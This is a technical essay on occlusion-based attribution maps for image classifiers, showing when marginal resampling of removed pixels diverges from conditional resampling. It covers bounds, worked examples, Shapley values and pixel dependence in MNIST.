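# Marginal and conditional resampling in occlusion-based attribution: when pixel dependence can be ignored

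## Why must an occlusion method replace the pixels it removes, and what can it use?

Occlusion is a technique for explaining an image classifier's output for a single image. The classifier returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "saxophone". Occlusion removes a region of the image, replaces its pixels with other values, and records the change in the classifier's output. If the probability of "dog" drops sharply when the muzzle is removed, the muzzle probably mattered. Repeating the removal across the image produces an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. The technique requires running the classifier many times, but not access to its internals.

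The attribution map depends heavily on the replacement values, or fill, which are produced by a procedure called an imputer. Some imputers fill the region with one colour. Others draw the fill at random, either from what that region contains across all images, ignoring the pixels around it (marginal resampling), or from what could plausibly be there given the pixels that remain (conditional resampling). Marginal resampling is much easier. A common view holds that it does little harm on handwritten digits but real harm on photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on one another. Whether that view is right depends on what each kind of fill computes, and therefore on why a fill is needed.

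### No input means "missing"

An image is stored as a list of numbers, and a trained classifier is a function $f$ of the complete list. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers. If we leave out the numbers that show the muzzle, $f$ is undefined, just as $a+b$ is undefined when $b$ is missing.

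"The output without this region" needs a definition. Let $R$ be the removed region and $S$ the remaining pixels, so that the image $x$ splits into $x_R$ and $x_S$. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods that remove features, requires an extended function $F(x,S)$ that equals $f(x)$ when $S$ is the whole image and gives the same value for any two images that agree on $S$. The second condition ensures that the original values of the removed pixels do not affect the result. Many functions meet both conditions.

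In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed three strategies for removing one feature at a time from the input of classifiers in general: marking the feature as unknown, retraining the classifier without it, or averaging the output over the values the feature might have taken. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to image networks, where the first two strategies mostly fail.

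Few classifiers accept a pixel marked "unknown". A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, multiplies pixel values by small filters that slide across the image, so every pixel needs a value. Zero can't mark a pixel as unknown because it already represents a colour.

Retraining a network for every region is slow. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for about 12 days on a single graphics card. Cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 regions, so training a network for each would take more than six years at that speed. Modern hardware shortens this a great deal, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) raise another objection in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Separately trained models have no real tie to the original one, so it is odd to present their outputs as an explanation of it. A faster alternative is to train one network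 on images with random patches missing. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacking out half the patches during training, and the resulting convolutional network changed its predictions much less often when patches were removed. However, it was still a different network from the original, so this approach doesn't help someone audit a classifier already in use.

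That leaves averaging, except in vision transformers, which can process an image with pixels missing. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers can work with a shorter list of tokens, so one can remove a patch by deleting its token. Jain and colleagues compared deleting tokens in a transformer with blacking out patches for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, while the transformer kept its original prediction with large parts of the image gone. With a quarter of the image missing, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. When the transformer's prediction did change, the new one stayed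 close in meaning to the original.

This is good evidence that deleting tokens disturbs a transformer less than painting over pixels disturbs a convolutional network. The choice of fill still matters, however, because deletion can only remove whole patches of the grid and can't be used on the many convolutional networks already deployed. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the output on a shortened token list equals the average output over the possible contents of the missing patch, which the third strategy requires.

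### Constant fills

The simplest imputer fills the removed region with one colour. To test whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a photograph of a Pomeranian dog, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the face. With the face covered and a nearby ball still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. They show three pictures, so this is a demonstration more than a measurement, but the grey colour alone is unlikely to explain effects this large.

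Their preprocessing subtracts the average training image from every input, so a grey near that average reaches the network as numbers near zero. *Explaining by Removing* therefore lists this method under "zeros". After the subtraction, black is near the bottom of the input range, which runs from roughly −128 to 128. In code that skips the subtraction, zero is black, so two people who both report that they "set the pixels to zero" may have used different colours.

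Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution exactly in a linear model without a constant term. Jain and colleagues point out that this argument for a zero fill weakens when the model has bias terms or when only part of the image is set to zero. A uniform square in the middle of a photograph also adds four straight edges, and image networks respond to edges.

A fixed fill colour also gives a score of exactly zero to any region that already has that colour, however much the classifier relies on it, because replacing the region changes nothing. With a black fill, for example, a black cat gets no importance. Filling with the mean colour instead pushes regions that resemble the mean towards low importance, as Chen and colleagues note.

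Blurring the region seems gentler, but it assumes that the classifier depends on fine detail, and a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain. *Explaining by Removing* says that blurring does not count as removal, since the blurred patch is computed from the pixels it should hide and so breaks the second condition on $F$. Another option is noise. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of the grey-square method, by Zhou and colleagues, that uses a patch of randomized pixel values instead. Random speckle hides the content thoroughly, but using it assumes that speckle is neutral to the classifier.

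Users of LIME face the same choice. LIME explains a model by switching many regions of an image on and off at random and fitting a simple additive model to the resulting outputs. The regions are usually superpixels, groups of adjacent pixels that LIME removes and scores as one feature. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes the fill as black, while *Explaining by Removing* gives grey as an example of a user-set default.

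The fill colour can change which regions LIME ranks as most important. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was barely better than between random explanations. In the same study, blacking out parts of a photograph of a flatworm made the network predict "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of black squares. The network was classifying the grid of black squares, which does look like a crossword. Across ImageNet, with half of each image blacked out at random, predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze and carton.

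LIME and these tests remove many patches at once. A single small window disturbs the image less, so the size of the bias does not carry over directly to a sliding-window map. The choice of replacement is still arbitrary, because nothing in the method justifies grey over black, and the map changes with that choice.

### Drawing the fill at random

The third strategy replaces the single colour with many candidate fills and averages the classifier's output over them. The result is the removed-region score. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common choices as one formula with an interchangeable part:

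$$v_q(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim q}\big[f(x_S, x_R)\big].$$

In words: keep the remaining pixels as they are, draw the removed ones from a distribution $q$, and average the outputs. A constant fill is the case where $q$ puts all its weight on one set of values. Marginal resampling takes $q = p(x_R)$, the distribution of that region over all images:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim p(x_R)}\big[f(x_S, x_R)\big].$$

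Conditional resampling takes $q = p(x_R \mid x_S)$, the distribution of that region among images whose remaining pixels match the ones at hand:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim p(x_R \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, x_R)\big].$$

The conditional formula came first in the logic of the method. If the classifier's outputs were true class probabilities, elementary probability would fix what remains after forgetting $x_R$:

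$$p(c \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_R} p(x_R \mid x_S)\, p(c \mid x_S, x_R).$$

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko started from this sum but replaced $p(x_R \mid x_S)$ with $p(x_R)$, because modelling the conditional distribution over many features quickly becomes infeasible. They introduced marginal resampling as an approximation, which they justified by assuming that the removed feature is independent of the others.

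That assumption is false for photographs. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a clear blue sky. Marginal resampling will sometimes put a red pixel in the middle of the sky because red is common enough across all photographs, even though it almost never appears there. Conditional resampling would replace the removed patch with more blue, so the classifier's output would hardly change and the patch would score near zero. Under conditional resampling, a region scores high only if the classifier relies on it and it can't be predicted from the rest of the image.

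Marginal resampling needs only a set of images to copy pixels from, whereas conditional resampling needs an estimate of $p(x_R \mid x_S)$, the distribution of the removed pixels given those that remain. Zintgraf and colleagues estimated it with a Gaussian model of small patches, and later work used generative networks.

When $x_R$ and $x_S$ are independent, the two distributions are the same, so the two scores are too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the marginal and conditional values agree only when the features are mutually independent. This is true if the values must agree for every classifier and every region, but it is too strong for a given classifier. A classifier that ignores $R$ returns the same output for every fill, so the two scores match however strongly the pixels depend on each other. In other cases, the dependence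 and the classifier together determine the size of the gap between the scores.

The word "marginal" covers two procedures that people easily confuse. Zintgraf and colleagues take the whole patch at the same position in another image and paste it in. This draws from the joint distribution $p(x_R)$. The patch is a real piece of a photograph with its textures intact, and the mismatch lies between the patch and its new surroundings. The other procedure draws each pixel separately from that pixel's own distribution, which amounts to

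$$q = \prod_{i \in R} p(x_i).$$

A 10-by-10-pixel patch made this way can take each of its hundred pixels from a different image, and it looks like coloured static in a photograph.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the "marginal" from the "product of marginals" and observe that the product makes the stronger assumption. Copying a patch ignores the dependence between the region and the rest of the image, and drawing each pixel independently also ignores the dependence within the region. The two procedures are the same for a single pixel, so the distinction did not arise for a method that removed one feature at a time, only once Zintgraf and colleagues began to remove patches. If an experiment draws pixels independently and produces bad maps, we cannot tell which of the two assumptions caused them.

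### From fills to an attribution map

Zintgraf and colleagues spell out the whole procedure, and with a different imputer at step 3 it serves equally for marginal and conditional resampling:

1. Choose a class $c$, a window of $k$ by $k$ pixels and a number of draws $M$. Run the classifier on the intact image and keep $p(c \mid x)$.
2. Place the window on the image. The pixels inside it are $R$ and all the others are $S$.
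3. Draw $M$ fills, paste each into its own copy of the image, and run the classifier on every copy.
4. Average the $M$ probabilities for class $c$. This estimates the removed-region score, $p(c \mid x_S)$.
5. Compare it with $p(c \mid x)$ and add the resulting score to every pixel in the window.
6. Move the window one pixel along and repeat. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that covered it.

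Zintgraf and colleagues used windows of width $k = 10$ and $M = 10$ draws per window, having seen no significant difference with more draws. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels the window has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions, so one map takes about 462,000 runs of the classifier. Their average times were 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for three networks of the period. An interior pixel belongs to 100 windows and a corner pixel to only one, so most of the map is an average over neighbourhoods, and large windows make it blurry. Very small windows give maps that are hard to read, although Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect.

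For the comparison in step 5 they follow Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and use the weight of evidence, the log-odds of the class on the full image minus the log-odds after the removal:

$$\text{WE}_R(c \mid x) = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_S), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Scores are measured in bits. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the full image and 0.6 with the region removed. The odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the region scores log₂ 9 − log₂ 1.5 ≈ 2.6 bits. A positive score marks evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it, since removing the region made the classifier more confident in the class. In a photograph that a network correctly labelled "cockatoo", Zintgraf and colleagues found that the bird's face scored positive and parts of its body scored negative, probably because the white body also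 supported the runner-up class, white wolf.

The procedure averages the probabilities before converting the result to log-odds. Fills that give 0.99 and 0.5 average to 0.745, or 1.5 bits, whereas averaging their separate log-odds would give 3.3 bits. The logarithm also stretches the ends of the probability scale, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 counts for 3.3 bits and a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 for only 1.2. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself, so their map of a confident prediction would look quite different even with identical fills.

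At a probability of exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite. The Laplace correction prevents this by adjusting every probability before the logarithm:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $K$ the number of classes. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992, or 10.3 bits, and a probability of 0 becomes −20.3 bits. Values in the middle barely move; 0.9 turns into 0.899.

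### Occlusion and the Shapley value

Occlusion removes one region and leaves all the others in place, which can mislead when regions duplicate each other. Take a classifier that outputs 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. Removing either eye changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this by averaging a feature's contribution over all orders in which one could add the features; Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied the idea to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ regions and $v(T)$ the removed-region score when only the regions in $T$ remain. Region $i$ then receives

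$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

Each eye now gets one half. In the term where $T$ contains every region except $i$, the bracket is $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, the output on the full image minus the output with region $i$ removed. This is the occlusion score, measured as a plain difference, and its weight in the sum is $1/d$. Every other term compares outputs on images with at least one more region missing, down to an image with no original pixels, so the Shapley value depends on the imputer far more than occlusion does.

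## How large is the error from ignoring pixel dependence?

A two-pixel image can show how much the two kinds of resampling differ. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the two match with probability $a$. The classifier outputs 0.9 when they match and 0.1 when they differ. Our image is (1, 1), so its output is 0.9, and we remove the second pixel. We invented this example, and the derivations below without a named source are also unpublished, but readers can check them all by hand with elementary probability.

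Marginal resampling ignores the first pixel and fills in a 1 half the time, so the removed-region score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. Conditional resampling uses the first pixel and fills in a 1 with probability $a$, so the score is $0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a$.

| Agreement $a$ | Marginal score | Conditional score | Marginal weight of evidence | Conditional weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
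| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 3.17 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 3.17 bits | 2.94 bits |

The choice between marginal and conditional resampling makes little difference when the pixels are nearly independent, but when they usually agree, the marginal weight of evidence is almost six times the conditional one. The conditional figure is low because the second pixel can usually be predicted from the first. The marginal figure is high because the classifier compares the two pixels, and half of the marginal fills make matching pixels differ.

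We call the difference between the marginal and conditional scores an error because we treat the conditional score as the target. That is the right target if we want the probability of the class when the second pixel is unknown. Whether an explanation should report that probability is a separate, disputed question.

### A formula for the gap

Both scores average the same outputs, only with different weights. If $u$ runs over the possible fills, subtracting the conditional average from the marginal one gives the gap:

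$$\Delta(x_S) = \sum_u f(x_S,u)\,\big[p(u) - p(u \mid x_S)\big].$$

For $a = 0.95$ this is 0.9 × (0.50 − 0.95) + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.50 − 0.86 = −0.36. The difference is negative because marginal resampling lowers the output more than conditional resampling does, which makes the region look more important.

The brackets add up to zero, because both distributions sum to 1. Adding a constant to $f$ therefore leaves the gap unchanged, and only the spread of the outputs across fills matters. Let $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest outputs, and subtract their midpoint from $f$. What remains is never larger than half the range, so

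$$|\Delta(x_S)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{\max}-f_{\min})\sum_u \big|p(u)-p(u\mid x_S)\big| = (f_{\max}-f_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}(x_S).$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no fill in common. For the two pixels it equals $a - 0.5$ and the range is 0.8, so the bound comes to 0.36 and 0.04. These equal the gaps in the table because the classifier gives its highest output to the fill that the first pixel makes more likely. Most classifiers' outputs won't follow the dependence this closely, so their gaps will be smaller than the bound.

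Lin and colleagues use the same step to bound a different quantity, the change in a conditional score when the remaining pixels change slightly. They multiply the total variation distance by $2B$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, $2B$ is 2 and the range is at most 1, so using the range instead halves the bound.

### From one image to the average image

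Total variation distance differs from image to image, and for a real patch it is hard to estimate. Mutual information is a more familiar summary. It equals the average, over images, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(x_S) = \sum_u p(u\mid x_S)\,\ln\frac{p(u\mid x_S)}{p(u)},$$

which grows as the surroundings make the fill more predictable. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so

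$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \le (f_{\max}-f_{\min})\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(x_R;x_S)}.$$

The range must now cover all images, and the mutual information $I$ must be in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

In the two-pixel example, $a = 0.95$ gives a mutual information of 0.495 nats, and the bound is 0.398 against a true gap of 0.36. At $a = 0.55$ the mutual information is 0.005 nats, and the bound agrees with the true gap of 0.04 to three decimal places. Cutting the mutual information by a factor of a hundred therefore cuts the bound by only a factor of ten.

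The average gap can be small even when a few images have large gaps. The same argument shows that the mean squared gap is at most the squared range times $I/2$, which limits how many such images there can be. If $I$ is 0.005 nats and outputs lie between 0 and 1, at most one image in a hundred can have a gap of 0.5 or more.

These results don't carry over directly to scores in bits. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so a small bound on the gap in probability doesn't guarantee a small gap in a map of weights of evidence, especially where the classifier is very confident.

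Bounds of this kind have been published for related problems. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) bounds the error in a feature's importance over a whole dataset when the samples come from a wrong model of the dependence. For a bounded model, and under a smoothness condition, the error is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the true and the assumed dependence. If independence is assumed, this divergence is the mutual information among all the features. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) bounds the expected error of two shortcuts for computing Shapley values, using "absolute mutual information", which is never smaller than ordinary mutual information.

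### Two Gaussian pixels

Correlation is easier to picture than nats. If two pixels have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $\rho$, their mutual information is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

For weak correlations this is about $\rho^2/2$, and the bound on the average gap becomes roughly the range times $\rho/2$.

A classifier that outputs 1 if the removed pixel is above its mean and 0 otherwise gives an actual gap to compare with the bound. Its marginal score is always 0.5, while its conditional score is the probability that the pixel is above its mean given its neighbour's value. The absolute gap between the two scores averages $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

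| Correlation | Mutual information (nats) | Bound on average gap | Average gap of this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The bound is useful at a correlation of 0.1, where ignoring the dependence moves any classifier's score by at most about 5 per cent of the output range on average. At 0.95 it rules out very little, since it allows an average gap of three-quarters of the range. At 2 nats, or a correlation of about 0.991, it rules out nothing, because it allows a gap as large as the range itself.

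The gap can be small even when the bound is loose. For example, a classifier that ignores the removed pixel has no gap, however strongly that pixel correlates with the others. Low mutual information can show that the error from marginal resampling is small, but when mutual information is high, we have to examine the classifier to tell whether the error is large.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier never compares one pixel with another, so one might expect it to be safe. Write it as $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The terms for the remaining pixels cancel in the gap formula, which leaves

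$$\Delta(x_S) = \sum_{i \in R} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i] - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid x_S]\big),$$

the region's weights times the shift in its expected value. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, a study of the method that Zintgraf and colleagues brought to images, derive the conditional side of this. Removing a single feature $j$ changes the output by $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid x_S])$. Under marginal resampling the plain mean takes the place of the conditional one.

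We can make the two-pixel classifier linear by setting $f = 0.1 + 0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2$, which still gives 0.9 for the image (1, 1). The marginal score is 0.70 and the conditional score at $a = 0.95$ is 0.88, so the gap is 0.18, half what it was before. An additive model doesn't respond to mismatches between the fill and its surroundings, but a gap remains because the surroundings still predict the fill. For any classifier of the form $g(x_S) + h(x_R)$, the gap is the mean of $h$ minus its conditional mean.

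Blücher and colleagues simulated the extreme case with correlated Gaussian features. As the correlation approached 1, the conditional score of each feature on its own went to zero, because its missing value could be inferred from the feature correlated with it. Shapley values, in contrast, split the credit evenly between the correlated features.

Only the mean of the fill affects a linear classifier's average score, so covering a region with a square of its average colour gives exactly the same score as averaging over thousands of marginal draws. The two methods generally differ for a neural network. They also differ for the probabilities from logistic regression, which is linear only in the log-odds.

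The marginal and conditional approaches can give different results even when features are uncorrelated. Let $x_1$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and let $x_2 = x_1^2$, so their correlation is zero. For the linear classifier $f = x_2$ on an image with $x_1 = 1$, removing $x_2$ gives a marginal score of 2/3 and a conditional score of 1. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) states that the two approaches give the same results when features are uncorrelated, which is true for Gaussian features, where zero correlation implies independence, but not in general. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the two approaches give the same Shapley values if all the features are independent. For a single occlusion, it is enough that the removed region is independent of the rest of the image.

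### How the gap spreads through a Shapley value

For plain occlusion, switching between the two kinds of resampling changes a region's score by exactly one gap, whereas a Shapley value combines many gaps. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), a feature with weight zero in a linear model has a marginal Shapley value of zero, but its conditional Shapley value is zero only if the feature is independent of the others. In Gnasso's example, the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but does not appear in $f$. Gnasso measures importance as a feature's share of the output variance. Marginal resampling assigns 4 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while conditional resampling assigns them 2.72 and 1.28.

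Each conditional figure is a feature's average gain over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_2$ comes first, it predicts 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance that $x_1$ contributes, which is 2.56 out of 4. If it comes after $x_1$, it adds nothing, so its average is 1.28. For $x_1$ the gains are 4 and 1.44, with an average of 2.72. Plain occlusion of $x_2$ would give zero under both kinds of resampling, because $x_1$ stays in place and the model does not use $x_2$. The two kinds of resampling disagree only when $x_1$ is missing too.

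The total is 4 in both versions because the two scores are equal at both ends of the sum, on the full image and with every pixel removed. In the latter case, no surroundings are left to condition on. Ignoring dependence therefore changes how the credit is distributed but not the total.

Drawing each pixel separately adds an error on top of the gap, because it ignores the dependence between pixels inside the removed region. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two binary features that are always equal and the function $x_1 x_2$. The average output is 0.5 when the features are drawn together and 0.25 when they are drawn separately. To account for this error, the bound adds a second term to the mutual information. This term measures how strongly the pixels inside the region depend on one another. The bound doesn't need it for an imputer that pastes whole patches from other images.

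### Interaction is a different problem

Sarpong and Commey make the stronger claim that occlusion, which estimates the Shapley value from a single term of the sum, is unbiased (right on average) when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside, but an example in their survey contradicts this.

For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with removed features filled with zero, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. Either feature alone gives an output of 0 and the two together give 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, as Sarpong and Commey also report. A zero fill doesn't depend on the data distribution, so this discrepancy remains even when the features are independent.

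The cause is the interaction between the two features. Occlusion credits each feature with the whole joint effect, so the attributions sum to 2 when the output is 1. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs only one visible eye, the interaction has the opposite sign, and neither eye gets any credit.

The claim is still false with random fills. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips, the average output is 0.25 with both removed and 0.5 with one removed. Occlusion then gives each feature 0.5, while its Shapley value is 0.375, the average of 0.25 and 0.5.

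Perhaps Sarpong and Commey meant the weaker statement that, under independence, marginal draws give the correct conditional score for the one term that occlusion uses. That is true, but their formula for occlusion fills the patch with a fixed reference value rather than a draw. In the coin-flip example, the zero fill gives a score of 1, while the draws give 0.5.

Occlusion matches the Shapley value when the classifier is additive and the features are independent. Blücher and colleagues prove this for linear models. They also analyze the product of $N$ independent features, each with mean zero. In that case, each occlusion score is $N$ times the Shapley value, so both methods rank the features the same way.

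### What makes the gap small

The gap formula multiplies outputs by differences in probability. A small gap therefore needs small differences, or outputs that do not follow them. One can rewrite the formula to show this:

$$\Delta(x_S) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{u \sim p(u)}\!\left(f(x_S,u),\ \frac{p(u\mid x_S)}{p(u)}\right).$$

The ratio measures how much more or less plausible a fill becomes once we see its surroundings. The gap is zero if the output is uncorrelated with that ratio.

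When the region depends only weakly on its surroundings, the ratio stays near 1 for every fill. This is the only one of the conditions that works for every classifier and every kind of region.

The average gap is also small when a region hardly varies, even if its few variations depend strongly on the rest of the image. Mutual information can't exceed the region's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its contents before we see anything else. A pixel that is black in 999 images out of 1,000 and white in the other has an entropy of about 0.008 nats, so the average gap is at most 6 per cent of the range. The corners of handwritten-digit images are a plausible case. But on the rare image where a pen stroke runs into the corner, the surroundings may make white the likely value, and the gap can approach the full range.

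The third possibility is that the classifier doesn't react to what the surrounding pixels predict about the region, though it may react to other things there. For example, the surroundings may determine how bright a patch of lawn should be but not whether a ball is lying on it. If the classifier responds to the ball and not to the brightness, there is little or no gap, however predictable the brightness is.

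Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier has this property, because marginal fills create images that the test set doesn't contain. If the two pixels always have the same value, (1, 0) never occurs. Suppose one classifier outputs 0.1 on (1, 0) and another outputs 0.9, but their outputs are the same on every image that does occur. When the second pixel is removed from (1, 1), both have a conditional score of 0.9, but the first has a marginal score of 0.5 and the second has one of 0.9. More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that two models that agree on all realistic inputs have identical conditional scores, while their marginal scores can differ by an amount that grows with the share of fills producing unrealistic inputs.

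### Weak correlations between pairs of pixels prove little

Low correlation between pairs of pixels does not imply that a patch is nearly independent of its surroundings.

A pixel can be weakly correlated with each of its neighbours and still be highly predictable from all of them together. Suppose the removed pixel has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 99 surrounding pixels, which are independent of each other, and all 100 are jointly Gaussian. Each neighbour explains 1 per cent of the removed pixel's variance, so together they explain 99 per cent. The mutual information between the removed pixel and all its neighbours is 2.3 nats, compared with 0.005 nats for any single neighbour, and the bound on the gap is then too loose to be useful.

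Enlarging the removed region has a similar effect. Suppose each pixel in a 10 by 10 patch has a correlation of 0.1 with its own partner outside the patch, and the pairs are independent of one another. Their mutual information then adds up to 0.50 nats, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.50 of the range. On a typical image the total variation distance is about 0.38, so a classifier that combines the 100 pixels in the right way would have a gap of that size. A classifier that uses only one pixel would still have a small gap.

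Pixels can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Suppose two pixels are independent fair coin flips and a third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, not just uncorrelated, but together they determine the remaining one. If the third pixel is removed, conditional resampling always restores its original value, whereas marginal resampling gets it wrong half the time.

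One strongly dependent pair of pixels, one inside a patch and one outside, is enough to show that the whole patch depends strongly on its surroundings, because the mutual information between the patch and its surroundings is at least as large as that between any such pair. Weak dependence between pairs does not rule out strong dependence for the patch, which matters when interpreting measurements on digits and photographs.

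### Three things "harmless" can mean

People who call marginal resampling harmless for some kind of image may mean that it gives the same scores as conditional resampling, ranks the regions in the same order, or leads the user to the same conclusion. One of these can be true when another is false.

The bounds above directly address only the strictest test, whether marginal and conditional scores are equal, but they also constrain rankings. If every gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and we score regions by the drop in probability, two regions whose marginal scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ must keep their order under conditional resampling. Regions with closer scores may swap places. The ranking can also stay the same when the gaps are large, provided all the scores shift by about the same amount.

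The ranking can swap if the two-pixel example is part of a larger image with another region that scores 1.5 bits under both kinds of resampling because it is independent of everything else. Marginal resampling gives our pixel 3.17 bits and ranks it first. Conditional resampling also ranks it first at $a = 0.55$, with 2.94 bits, but at $a = 0.95$ it gives the pixel 0.55 bits and ranks the other region first.

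Whether the difference between 3.17 and 0.55 bits matters depends on what the user wants to know. Both values indicate that the classifier uses the pixel, but they lead to different choices about which region to examine first. In Gnasso's simulation, the two methods disagreed even about whether a feature was used. The unused feature $x_2$ was significant in all 60 datasets under the conditional method, but in only 5 per cent of them under the marginal method, about the rate expected by chance.

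A swap can also be harmless. Someone checking whether a horse detector relies on a photographer's watermark needs to know how important the watermark is compared with the horse. If the two methods disagree only about whether the head or the legs matter more, either map is adequate for that check.

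## Are the pixels of handwritten digits weakly dependent?

MNIST is the usual example of an image dataset on which marginal resampling does no harm. It contains 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Each image shows a white digit on a black background in 28 by 28 (784) grey-scale pixels. Near the border, knowing a pixel's neighbours adds little information about its value, because it is almost always black. In the middle, the neighbours are much more informative, so if marginal resampling is safe here, the reason is not that the pixels hardly depend on one another.

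### The border and the centre

MNIST digits are scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which is placed in a 28 by 28 frame with the digit's centre of mass in the middle. At least 384 of each image's 784 pixels are therefore black. The box moves a little from image to image, but 67 pixels are black in all 60,000 training images.

If a region consists only of such pixels, marginal and conditional resampling both fill it with black, so the two scores are identical for any classifier. A wider band around these pixels contains ink only occasionally, and the average gap there is small because the region has so little entropy. Consistent with this, *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* (2021) reports that the estimated mutual information between parts of an MNIST image drops towards the edges, where the image is blank.

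In the centre, ink comes in continuous strokes a few pixels wide, and a rough calculation shows how strongly that ties neighbouring pixels together. Suppose a row of 20 central pixels crosses one stroke, 3 pixels wide, that could lie anywhere along the row. Each pixel is then white with probability $p = 0.15$. It differs from its right-hand neighbour only where the stroke begins or ends, so with probability $q$ of about 2 in 20. For pixels that are either black or white, the correlation between neighbours is

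$$\rho = 1 - \frac{q}{2p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.255} \approx 0.61.$$

Consecutive pixels along a stroke have the same value more often than this. Real digits have grey edges and uneven strokes, so the true correlations will vary between pixels. But they would have to be far lower for independence to be a fair approximation.

The pixels of handwritten digits may be at least as dependent as those of photographs. *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2021) estimates the mutual information between an inner square patch and the rest of the image, for both MNIST and Tiny Images, a set of small photographs. One estimation method gives a higher value for MNIST at some patch sizes. Another method, which fits a Gaussian model to the correlations between pixels, gives an estimate for the photographs that grows almost in proportion to the side of the patch. For MNIST, the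 estimate grows in roughly the same way up to a side of about 15 pixels, then levels off and falls, partly because of the black border around each digit.

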